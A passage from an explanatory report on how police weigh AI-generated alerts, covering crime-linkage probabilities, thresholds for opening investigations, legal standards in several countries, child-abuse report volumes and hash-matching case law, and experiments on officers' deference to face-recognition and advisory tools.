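| No offence | 70% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 29% |

The 0.6 stands for the seller's consistency and the 0.02 for how distinctive the cloth is. The calculation is far more sensitive to the 0.02, which the analyst has probably guessed. If a popular gun-cleaning mat is green and one seller in ten, lawful or unlawful, uses it, the chance that this is the same seller drops from 61% to 24%. The analyst could replace the guess by counting the green cloths in a few hundred unconnected gun adverts.

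At 61%, the advert is worth showing to the detectives, but there is a 39% chance that it is unrelated to their suspect. They should look for something that would be likely if he posted it and unlikely otherwise. A stain in the same place on both cloths would be strong evidence, since two people's green cloths would rarely be stained in the same place. The detectives could also check whether their suspect was in custody when the advert appeared.

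If they rule him out, the other two explanations remain in their original proportions, because the cloth was equally likely under both. The chance that the new seller is another offender would then be about 26%, and the force would have to decide whether that justifies a separate investigation.

### Counting the cloth twice

Now suppose the force had loaded the first seller's photographs into the tool. The tool recognised the green cloth, used it to raise the alert and correctly reported a 61% chance that this was the same seller. The analyst starts from 61%, opens the photographs, notices the cloth and adjusts the estimate for it again, although the 61% already accounts for it.

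The error is easiest to see in odds. Before anyone considers the cloth, the odds that it is the same seller are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The cloth is 30 times as likely if he posted the advert (0.6 divided by 0.02), so the odds become 30 to 19, which is 61%. If someone then sees the same cloth and multiplies by 30 again, the odds become 900 to 19, or 98%, even though the software had already counted the cloth.

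The analyst would probably take this as confirmation, because the tool suggested a link and the photographs seemed to support it. To avoid counting the cloth twice, the analyst needs to know which features contributed to the alert. LATIS displays its five features, but if a tool gives only a score of 0.81, the analyst cannot tell whether that score already includes the cloth.

Features that depend on each other cause a milder version of the same problem. If a popular forum advises gun sellers to use certain phrases and a green cloth background, the wording and the cloth may both come from that advice, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent matches. Some linkage models ignore this dependence. A naive Bayes model, for example, multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent.

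Physical evidence can provide a separate check on a face match. At Cheshire Constabulary, an English police force, a forensic intelligence officer combines face matches, DNA and fingerprints to identify suspects in patterns of theft and similar crimes, according to the College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025). Two members of staff also check every face match independently before discussing it. Unlike a fingerprint from the scene, their agreement would not corroborate the match.

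### The cost of a false link and a missed link

Judd and colleagues estimated that police spend £1,040 investigating a false link between two frauds. For a missed link, they assumed that the fraudster commits one more offence and takes £1,690, the median loss in their data. If these were the only costs, police should follow up a link whenever its probability is above 38% (1,040 / (1,040 + 1,690)).

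The pistol advert passes that test, but the average link from Judd and colleagues' recommended model does not. The model's 190 false links would cost about £198,000 to investigate, while its 15 correct ones would prevent losses of about £25,000. Judd and colleagues call their method crude and note that it leaves out emotional and wider economic harm. It also leaves out the harm to people police wrongly suspect. Missed links and false links are both more serious in cases involving illegal guns, because a missed dealer may arm a killer and a false link may send armed officers to a collector's home.

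The right threshold also depends on what the police do next. Comparing the stains on two cloths takes a few minutes and doesn't harm the collector, so a 10% chance of a link might be enough to justify it, but searching his home needs much stronger grounds.

A false link can also damage the original case. If detectives are convinced that one person posted both adverts, and their suspect was in custody when the second appeared, they may wrongly clear him or look for an accomplice who does not exist. The error can also spread, because once the second account is in the file, a third advert has to resemble only one of the two to seem connected. When software builds groups from linked pairs, a single wrong pair can merge a series of five offences with a series of four, so that all nine look like one person's work.

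When police miss a link, each team sees only part of a series. Investigators in the two New York precincts each had a report of a shoplifter with a drill and a needle, but neither report alone showed that he had done it elsewhere. Detectives may drop several weak cases that together would have made one strong case. Missed links, like wrongly discarded items, tend to go unnoticed, so a force that judges its tools by complaints will mostly hear about false links.

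### Confirmation bias after the join

Once the detectives add the new seller to their case, they will interpret whatever they learn about him with that case in mind. If he prefers private messages, they may take that as secrecy, although many lawful sellers prefer them too. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it more weight than evidence against it. A false link exposes the detectives to this bias by giving them both a suspect and a theory.

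Filtering options in linkage tools save time, but they can make the problem worse by letting people hide differences that would count against a link. Patternizr lets investigators filter results by details they consider important, such as burglaries of tools from construction sites. Three of the NCA analysts in the LATIS study asked for a way to hide behaviours that did not interest them, and one wanted to remove features that seemed irrelevant to a case. An analyst who is sure that the green cloth matters could filter for green cloths and see only results that support that belief.

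Other tools now search the evidence inside a single case. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026) describes two, Closure and Longeye. Detectives load jail calls, interviews, photographs and old documents, and the software transcribes and labels them so that detectives can search everything at once. It returns passages in response to a detective's search rather than as alerts, and they come from a file that already has a suspect.

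Such a search can find evidence that people would probably have missed. In a San Diego Union-Tribune article, republished as Government Technology's *Can a New AI-Powered Platform Help Police Close Cases?* (2026), Longeye's founder, Guillaume Delépine, said the software went through 537 jail calls in a homicide case and flagged one exchange in which a man appeared to admit shooting a woman. In another case, police already believed the same people had committed two robberies about an hour's drive apart. The software searched roughly 300,000 phone records and found seven devices that had been near both. Four belonged to telemarketing companies. The other three communicated only with one another, which made them a much better lead than the shared locations alone. If police were wrong about the connection between the robberies, however, some phones might still have been near both by chance.

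In another case, a priest read a suspect a Bible passage in Spanish about confessing sins, and Longeye flagged it as an admission of guilt. Investigators listened to the 15-second clip, realised what it was and moved on. Delépine offered this as proof that the safeguard works. Amy Kimpel, a law professor who directs an innocence clinic in San Diego, questioned how many investigators would move on if a mistake were less obvious. She also pointed out that investigators search for incriminating material, and asked what happens to evidence in the suspect's favour.

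Kimpel's objection applies even if every passage the software returns is accurate. A detective who searches thousands of pages for signs of guilt will probably find some, and may never see the message that gives the suspect an alibi. Listening to the original recording can catch a misread passage, but it can't reveal one that nobody searched for. Delépine replies that overworked detectives take mental shortcuts, and that faster searches give them time to think. That is plausible, but only if they spend some of that time looking for evidence against their theory. Neither he nor Kimpel offered figures on how often detectives do this.

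Closure can examine the evidence and suggest alternative theories and suspects. This could counter confirmation bias, depending on when detectives use it. Sean Case, the police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, told Axios that it helps them "tighten up loose ends" before trial. By then, detectives have committed to a suspect and may treat an alternative as an argument to rebut. The same suggestion would be more useful when they are deciding whether to join the cases.

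New evidence also continues to arrive after a flagged item is added to an investigation. In *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), one participant observed that new data come in "all the time", and another wanted the tool to take new information into account. A tool can recalculate a score in seconds, but detectives who have spent a month treating two sellers as one person will find it harder to change their minds, which is a reason to record the link as provisional from the start. For the pistol advert, the file should record that the link is based on the wording and the green cloth, and that the tool may already have included the cloth in its score.

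## Opening a new investigation on the strength of an alert

If the detectives rule out their suspect, there is no existing case to which they can add the pistol advert, and the chance that its seller is another offender is about 26%. To open a new investigation, the force needs a legal basis, enough staff and some assurance that nobody else is already investigating the seller.

### From an alert to an open case

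The analyst first verifies the item by reading the advert itself, to avoid proposing an investigation into a toy gun. The analyst also saves a copy in case the seller deletes the advert, and notes which account posted it and when.

Next, the analyst checks for duplicates by searching police records for the account name, phone number, internet address and photographs, in case another team already has them. In May 2021 Yahoo and Google separately flagged email accounts that were sending child sexual abuse material, according to the US federal appeals court ruling *United States v. Brillhart* (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). One Yahoo account and one Google account had the same recovery phone number, and both email addresses included the user's date of birth. If the reports had gone to two officers who didn't compare these details, each could have opened a separate case on the same man. Duplicate investigations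 can also be dangerous, because two undercover teams may end up buying guns from each other.

A match in the records can also be misleading. An IP address identifies an internet connection, which a whole household may share, so two reports from the same address may concern different people.

If the item is new, the analyst asks what offence it may indicate, which for the pistol depends mainly on whether it fires. The analyst then applies the legal threshold, compares the lead with the force's other work and records the reason for the decision. The record should include the facts behind the decision, apart from the score, and what would lead the force to close the case. Otherwise a later officer can't tell whether a colleague disproved a lead or ran out of time, and may leave a good lead closed.

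Several of these steps went wrong in the case of Nico Lowers, described in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026). In September 2019 somebody uploaded 156 files to a Google Drive account, and Google's software matched all of them to known abuse images. Google reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that collects such reports. An NCMEC employee thought the IP address was in Bedford County, Virginia, and forwarded the report there. The sheriff's office did not act on it for half a year. When an investigator asked the internet provider and learned that the address was in Chesapeake, the office closed its file and sent the report on.

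Chesapeake police watched the house for four months and searched it in October 2020, more than a year after the upload. A couple lived there with two children, aged 8 and 13. Officers seized ten devices and found nothing illegal on them. The father then mentioned an older son, Nico, who had recently moved to North Carolina. Police there found abuse videos on his phone and later hundreds of images on drives in his flat.

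Google's alert was right, and the problems came from how people handled it. The request to the internet provider took less than a month, so an earlier one could have corrected the county in 2019. The court's account mentions no check on who lived at the address at the time of the upload. Such a check might have spared the family a search. But if Chesapeake police had dropped the case when the search found nothing, they would have abandoned a correct lead.

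### How much suspicion police need to begin

The US Attorney General's 2008 guidelines for domestic FBI operations set three levels of investigation. An assessment requires an authorised purpose, such as detecting crime, but no facts that point to an offence. Agents may check records, interview people and watch someone in public. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that a federal crime or a threat to national security may exist. It normally lasts up to six months, and agents may not use wiretaps or searches that require a warrant. A full investigation requires an "articulable factual basis", meaning specific facts that reasonably indicate such a crime or threat. This is a lower standard than probable cause, which a search warrant requires.

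An alert alone can therefore justify an assessment. It can probably also justify a preliminary investigation if it points to a particular federal crime, since a tool's output counts as information. An agent could hardly open a full investigation based on a score of 0.81, but might be able to open one based on the advert's contents. State and local police, who handle most US investigations, do not work under these guidelines.

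German law gives the authorities less choice. Under section 152 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, prosecutors must act on any prosecutable offence if there are sufficient factual indications of one, which lawyers call initial suspicion (*Anfangsverdacht*). The threshold is low. A hunch is not enough, but concrete facts only have to make an offence seem possible in the light of professional experience, and the police don't need a suspect. Once the facts reach the threshold, police and prosecutors must investigate, although prosecutors can later drop minor cases.

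Whether an alert creates initial suspicion depends on the facts it contains. A match with a known abuse image probably creates it, but a high score for an "unusual" car journey probably doesn't, because odd routes are lawful and the score does not indicate any offence. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted in 2014 that lawful conduct can contribute to initial suspicion, but only together with further indications. For the pistol, the resemblance to a known gun seller's adverts might be such an indication. If police are unsure, they can make limited inquiries to find out whether initial suspicion exists.

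Police in England and Wales decide separately whether to record a crime and whether to investigate. Under the Home Office's recording rules, they record a victim's report if, on the balance of probabilities, the events amount to a crime and no credible evidence contradicts this. For offences without an individual victim, which the rules call offences against the state, the evidence must clearly cover each element of the offence. Illegal possession of a gun is an offence against the state, so the pistol alert would not be enough to record a crime.

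An AI alert could be enough to start an inquiry. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 covers investigations whose purpose is to find out whether anyone has committed a crime. Officers must then pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from a suspect. The alert alone would not give officers the reasonable grounds they need for an arrest.

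### Weighing a wrong opening against a missed offence

Where the law allows either choice, police can weigh the costs of the two mistakes, as they can for a suggested link. Let *p* be the probability of an offence, *w* the cost of opening wrongly and *m* the cost of missing an offence. If police open a case, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *w*. If they don't, it is *p* × *m*. Opening is the better choice when:

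*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)

If missing an offence is as bad as opening an investigation where no offence occurred, police should open one when the probability of an offence is above 50%. If missing an offence is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

At 26%, the pistol advert fails the first test but easily passes the second. Opening an investigation is the better choice if missing a gun seller is more than about 2.8 times as bad as wrongly investigating a collector (the 74% chance that he is innocent, divided by 26%), so the force does not need to settle on an exact ratio. Most people would probably agree that it is, if the investigation involves only a few discreet checks.

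A 2% threshold is still uncomfortable, because at exactly that probability police would investigate 49 innocent people for every offender. The innocent people bear the harm of these mistakes, while the public gets the benefit. A force that chooses its own ratio can justify nearly any investigation, but if it writes the ratio down, others can at least dispute it. The rule also assumes that an investigation will uncover the offence if there is one. If only half of such investigations succeed, the threshold at a ratio of 1 to 50 rises from 2% to about 4%.

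In the invented example, the force opens a two-week inquiry. The officer records two grounds for it, the advert's familiar wording and the force's results from earlier alerts with similar scores. In the UK and the EU, a lawfully deactivated gun normally has a certificate, so the officer checks for one. Suppose 90% of lawful sellers and 10% of illegal sellers have a valid certificate for the gun. If the officer finds a valid certificate, the probability of an offence falls from 26% to about 4%. If not, it rises to 76%.

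The certificate is valid. The 4% chance that this is an illegal seller is still above the 2% threshold, but the remaining steps would be more intrusive. If missing an illegal seller is only five times as bad as wrongly searching a collector's home, the threshold for a search is 17%, and a search would also need a warrant. The officer closes the case and records the certificate so that the next alert about this seller does not lead to the same inquiry.

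### When there are more leads than staff

That calculation leaves out the work that staff would have to drop. If *r* is the value of that work, opening is worthwhile only when:

*p* > (*w* + *r*) / (*w* + *m*)

If *w* is 1 and *m* is 50, dropping work worth 10 on the same scale raises the threshold from 2% to 22%, and the pistol advert just passes. If the dropped work is worth 13, the threshold is 27% and investigating the advert has to wait, although nothing about the seller has changed.

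With many leads, staff can rank them by expected benefit per hour. They subtract the expected harm of wrongly opening an investigation from the harm they expect to prevent, then divide by the hours needed. In this invented table, the harm of wrongly opening an investigation is 1 for every lead.

| Lead | Chance of an offence | Harm if missed | Hours needed | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
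| Chat that suggests a child is in danger now | 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 19.8 |
| Pistol advert, before the certificate check | 26% | 50 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Upload of one known abuse image | 90% | 20 | 60 | 0.3 |

An officer with 15 hours should take the chat and the pistol. The leads rank in reverse order of probability, with the least probable first. This ranking depends mostly on the harm figures, which an officer often can't know in advance. For example, the person who uploaded one old image might also be abusing a child.

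### Millions of reports from online platforms

Police face this problem on the largest scale with reports of child sexual abuse material. US law requires online companies to report apparent material to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it, and NCMEC makes the reports available to police. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public made about 170,000 reports and companies made the rest. About 77% of all reports concerned users outside the US. Roughly 1.9 million, or more than 5,000 a day, concerned a specific US state.

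Much of the detection relies on hash matching. Software turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already judged to be abuse material. Other tools look for material or conduct that nobody has catalogued. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes using a large language model to find adverts that look harmless but seem to direct people to illegal material elsewhere, and software that looks for suspicious patterns in account activity. Unlike a hash match, a behavioural alert may not give police a particular file to check, only a reason to look for one.

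### Files that nobody has viewed

The Fourth Amendment, the US constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, limits the government but not private companies. If a Google employee has opened a file, police may generally look at it too, but they need a warrant to go further than the private search did. Companies often send hash-matched files without anyone opening the user's copy, and courts disagree about whether the match itself counts as a private search.

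In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that an agent needed a warrant to open four email attachments that Google had reported after matching their hashes. The Second Circuit agreed in 2024, as did the Fourth Circuit in March 2026. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the other way, and the Eleventh joined them in July 2026, in a passage reproduced in *CA11*, a post on a Fourth Amendment law blog. Police therefore need a warrant to open such a file in California or Virginia, but not in Florida or Texas.

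The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that a Google employee had already viewed the same image in another person's account, so the computer only spared a second person from having to view it. In the court's view, the officer was virtually certain to learn nothing important by looking at the image. The courts that disagree compare an unopened file to a sealed envelope. They add that privacy rights are personal, so Google's inspection of one person's copy doesn't remove another person's rights in their own copy.

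The two courts disagree partly about facts. The Eleventh Circuit had testimony that any change to a photograph changes its hash, so two files with the same hash are the same file. The Fourth Circuit had a Google affidavit saying that the matching finds "exact or very similar" images, and no evidence of how often it is wrong. A government lawyer there put the accuracy at more than one in 9.2 quintillion, then conceded that no expert in the case had said so. The argument for opening a file without a warrant is much weaker if the software sometimes matches different images.

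Police who need a warrant to view a flagged file may be able to use the alert to get one. In *United States v. Maher*, reproduced by Hall Approved, the Second Circuit wrote that a hash match "may well" give them probable cause. But The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media* reported that getting a warrant can take days or weeks, and that automated reports often lack the details an application needs.

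Companies can prevent much of this delay by having someone view the file before reporting it. In the Lowers case, Google and NCMEC staff had opened 31 of the 156 files. The Chesapeake detective opened at least three that nobody had viewed. She could probably have checked some of the 31 legally. The Fourth Circuit still allowed the evidence because its connection to the illegal search was too remote.

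In *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), a Seventh Circuit ruling reproduced by Law.co, the government conceded that a CyberTipline report alone does not give police probable cause to search the address behind it. Microsoft and Google had sent four reports about one Wisconsin address without anyone viewing the images. A state agent viewed the images without a warrant and described them in his application to search Peter Braun's house. A trial judge threw out the resulting evidence in 2025, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025).

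The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in August 2026. It found the application sufficient without the agent's descriptions, given the companies' record of reliable reports, a suggestive file name, and a 2015 report that Braun's son had seen him chatting online with very young girls. Only the 2015 report independently corroborated the companies' reports, since the file name came from Google's report. If the two companies checked against some of the same hashes, their four reports supported one another less than four independent reports would, although each company recorded the IP address separately.

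### How NCMEC and police sort the reports

Many reports contain copies of the same material. Only about half of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC staff label files with details such as the child's apparent age and any violence. Software then recognises later copies, so staff can concentrate on new material, which is more likely to show a child who is still being abused.

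NCMEC also separates "referrals", which have enough information for police to act on, from "informational" reports, which lack that information or contain widely shared images. In 2025 it identified more than 53,000 reports as urgent, about one in 400. Police receive the reports through a case management tool that lets them arrange their own queues and pass reports to other forces.

Putting known images at the back of the queue can delay the discovery of someone who is producing new ones. All the images in the reports about Braun matched known hashes, but after the search of his home and further investigation, prosecutors charged him with producing abuse material. A known image is weak evidence that someone is abusing a child now, but an officer can quickly look for stronger evidence, such as earlier reports about the same person.

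UK police can also search for faces in the Child Abuse Image Database. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reported that Police Scotland ran 193 such searches in 2023–24 and got 24 matches or verifications. That rate, about 12%, was much higher than for its searches of the Police National Database. Police Scotland keeps no data on how much these results helped, so its staff have little basis for ranking one kind of lead above another.

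### Reports that police cannot use

In early 2026, officers from the Internet Crimes Against Children network, which investigates these reports in the US, complained that Meta's AI was producing large numbers of unusable ones. Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent, told a New Mexico court that the many reports his unit received from Meta were often unhelpful, according to Arab 48's *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. An unnamed officer said reports to his department had doubled between 2024 and 2025. Thousands arrived each month, often without the image or text officers needed. Some described nothing criminal, and others suggested an offence but gave no way to identify a suspect.

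Meta replied that it had supported police for years and that the Justice Department had praised its fast cooperation, which had led to arrests. The officers gave no count of useless reports. NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million reports as referrals in 2025, which suggests that most contain information police can use. But its referrals and informational reports add up to about 2 million more than the total it received, and it doesn't explain why. A referral can also include a user's details and a picture without showing a crime.

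Some officers attribute the increase to the REPORT Act of 2024, which extended companies' reporting duties to online enticement and child sex trafficking and increased the penalties for failing to report. A company that misses an offence may face a penalty, while the police bear most of the burden of a useless report, so the company has a reason to report even when an offence is very unlikely. According to Arab 48, NCMEC cannot hold back unusable reports from the police.

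Amazon searched its AI training data for abuse material, and its reports to NCMEC rose from 64,195 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025. NCMEC's Fallon McNulty called the company "an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). None of the training-data reports included a location or a suspect, according to The Washington Times (2026). Amazon said in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024 and set up a separate channel to protect the quality of its other reports.

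Amazon staff later reviewed the material. Of 1,098,047 automated reports from a scan of billions of items, only 4,376 concerned real abuse material, and Amazon retracted the rest. Each report had about a 0.4% chance of being right, below even the 2% threshold. The company says it has since improved its detection and will include usable information where it has any.

The separate channel may have kept these reports away from local officers, but they still appeared in the national statistics. Amazon ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Readers could not tell whether the box meant that offenders were making images with AI or that a company had found old images in training data. A police force that planned its staffing around the headline figure could have prepared for AI-made images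 when the reports concerned old ones.

Other companies left out locations. Only 4% of Grindr's 111,000 reports contained usable location data, according to TechNadu's *8 Tech Giants’ CSAM Reporting Deficiencies Investigated Following NCMEC Documented Findings*. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into Meta, Amazon, Grindr and five other companies, which together had made 81% of the 2025 reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants CSAM*. The companies explained in June how they were improving. NCMEC later told Grassley that all eight had significantly improved their reporting and that police were receiving more reports they could act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

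Police can also lose good reports when companies stop scanning for abuse material. The temporary EU law that let platforms do this voluntarily expired on 3 April 2026. During an earlier legal gap that began in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Officers in those countries presumably had fewer useless reports to read, but also fewer that could help them find an abused child.

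## How far investigators defer to the tool

The calculations for joining and opening an investigation assume that whoever reviews an alert gives it the weight it deserves. Researchers have tested this mostly on members of the public, who compare faces for a small payment, and only a few experiments involved police officers or forensic examiners. In most of the experiments, people moved towards the tool's answer, but many also rejected it when it was right.

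### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 US adults to judge whether the two photographs in each of 78 pairs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds, and participants gave a first answer after it disappeared. They then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system and could revise their own without seeing the photographs again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right for 92.3% of pairs.

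With the system's help, participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but copying its answer every time would have raised it to 92.3%. Based on calculations from the published totals, the system was right in about nine out of ten disagreements. Participants switched to its answer in only about half of the disagreements where it was right, and gave up their own correct answer in about 40% of those where it was wrong. Roughly three-quarters of their final mistakes were on pairs that the system had judged correctly, so most of their mistakes came from relying on it too little.

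In the experiments reported in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people fell short of a perfect score even with a system that was always right. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people often overturned a system's correct answers and also missed its errors. Participants who trusted automation more gained more from its help.

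Copying the system was the best policy only because it was so accurate. Suppose a tool gives the right answer with probability *a*, a person does so with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. If there are only two possible answers, the share of disagreements in which the tool is right is:

*a*(1 − *h*) / (*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*))

With the accuracies from this experiment, 0.923 for the tool and 0.653 for people, the tool would be right in 86% of disagreements. The actual share was slightly higher because the pairs that the tool misjudged were also hard for people. If the tool's accuracy were only 0.60, the share would drop to 44%, and people should usually keep their own answer.

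Accepting half of a tool's suggestions can therefore be too little, as it was for Hua's participants, or too much. In the invented pistol case, only 15% of earlier alerts with similar scores involved illegal guns, so an analyst who believed half of such alerts would believe far too many. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, use the term "appropriate reliance" for the middle ground between stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance. The middle ground depends on the tool, so an officer can't find it without knowing how often the tool's alerts are right.

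### What a "same person" label changes

Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) was one of the first experiments on this kind of deference. Hua and colleagues report that its fictitious algorithm labelled 60% of face pairs correctly and 20% incorrectly, and left the other 20% unresolved. Participants matched faces better when the labels were right and worse when they were wrong, although the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

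Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation on 376 paid volunteers from Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged photographs of celebrities. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair. One group of them read that the labels came from a computer, and another read that they came from a human. Each pair had a "same" label for half of these volunteers and a "different" label for the other half, so the labels contained no information about the right answer.

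| Label | Same person, judged the same | Different people, judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The "same" label mostly led volunteers to make more false matches, and the "different" label led them to miss more true ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 73% and 75%, so a force that measured only accuracy would not notice the effect.

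Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people judge to be the same, and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they judge to be the same. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve. Then:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

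Sensitivity measures how well people tell matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones, and the criterion measures how much similarity they require before they call a pair a match. Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same" labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.39 with none. These differences were within the margin of error, which suggests that the labels didn't distract the volunteers. The criterion was 0.05 with "same" labels and 0.27 with "different" ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. The volunteers apparently accepted a weaker resemblance when a pair was labelled "same".

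The labels had a modest effect, moving answers by an average of 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. The difference was statistically significant for six of the 12 pairs. In a close case, a shift that small could still change an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

Labels from a human had almost exactly the same effect as labels from a computer, although 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and 8% said they distrusted a computer's. Apparent obedience to a machine may therefore be a more general response to hearing someone else's answer. A second officer who knows what the first one decided can be influenced in the same way, so there is good reason for Cheshire Constabulary's staff to check a face match independently before they discuss it.

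In one respect, wrong labels assigned at random are easier to catch than real algorithms' mistakes, most of which involve lookalikes that people also tend to confuse. An algorithm's answer also seems to influence people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the answer affected people more when the faces wore masks. A blurred frame from a security camera might have a similar effect, although neither experiment tested the labels on such images.

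### Scores, criminal records and the order of a list

In a police search, an operator usually sees several candidates for a probe image rather than just one. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) simulated this with 149 US adults who were not recruited as face examiners. The probe images came from real criminal investigations. For each one, the researchers found three similar-looking, presumably innocent people online and presented them as the software's candidates.

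In one task, three candidates' faces received "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 at random. Participants rated the similarity of the face with the 98 at 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.58 for the 90 and 3.20 for the 84. But the scores made no difference to whom participants chose as the perpetrator. Of the 110 who chose someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score and 33.6% chose the one with the lowest.

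In the other task, each candidate had a randomly assigned background. One had convictions for similar crimes, another was in prison when the crime happened, and the third had served in the military. Among the 84 participants who chose a candidate, 51% chose the man with the convictions. Another 26% chose the man who was in prison at the time and so could not have committed the crime, which suggests that some people were not reading carefully. About 86% of all participants also made at least two mistakes in a six-item attention check.

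The background may therefore have been more persuasive than the score, but the experiment can't establish this. The candidates were white in the first task and Black in the second, and most participants were white. People generally find faces of another race harder to compare, so race could explain the difference. The right person was never on the list, so the experiment could reveal false accusations but not missed offenders. In the first task, 74% of participants accused an innocent person, compared with 57% in the second.

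The best evidence on professionals comes from a study of fingerprint examiners. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists of candidate prints as part of their normal casework. Software had ranked the prints by similarity, and the researchers changed the order before the examiners saw them. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one. The position of the true match on the list also affected how often they wrongly rejected it.

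An examiner can therefore make both mistakes with one list, accepting a wrong print at the top and missing the right one further down. The participants were specialists who believed they were doing ordinary work, so the result is better evidence about police practice than most of the experiments on the public. But it concerns ranked lists of fingerprints, and an analyst with a single alert about an advert has no ranking to follow. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, a later article on fingerprint searches, also warns that the software's score can bias a comparison.

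### Advice that fits what officers already believe

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), surveyed Dutch police officers. Four local departments sent the survey to about 400 officers with street experience, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer chose between two places to intercept the fleeing offenders. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places at random.

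Interviews with other officers had shown which place police would normally prefer. For the cash machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The advice matched officers' professional judgement in half of the design and went against it in the other half. Some recommendations also came with a short explanation.

On a seven-point scale, officers' trust averaged about 5.25 for advice that fitted their judgement and 4.87 for advice that did not. The explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI and tend to follow it when it confirms what they already thought.

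The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. Officers' trust in advice they had reason to doubt still averaged 4.87 out of 7, which is fairly high. In the statistical model, an extra point of trust raised the odds of following a recommendation by about 28%, so a difference of 0.38 points would raise them by only about 10% through trust alone. The article does not report how often officers followed each kind of advice. The analysis also omits a group that received no AI advice, which could have shown how often officers would have chosen the same place anyway.

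It is also unclear whether the officers were biased. Neither place was the correct answer, and an officer who knows that cash machine robbers head for the motorway has good reason to believe a tool that sends police there. This is confirmation bias only if the officer gives that knowledge more weight than it deserves. To find out, researchers would need cases with known outcomes, including some in which the unexpected advice was right.

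Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023) covers three experiments in the Netherlands. The researchers found no sign that people deferred to an algorithm more than to a human expert. But as Selten and colleagues recount, people were more likely to accept advice that fitted existing stereotypes, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants shortly after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

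These experiments suggest that officers accept the tool's advice selectively rather than simply obeying it. Improving the software may therefore not be enough to reduce wrong decisions, because officers may still reject its advice when it is surprising, which is also when it is most useful. The wrong alerts they accept will tend to be those that match their suspicions.

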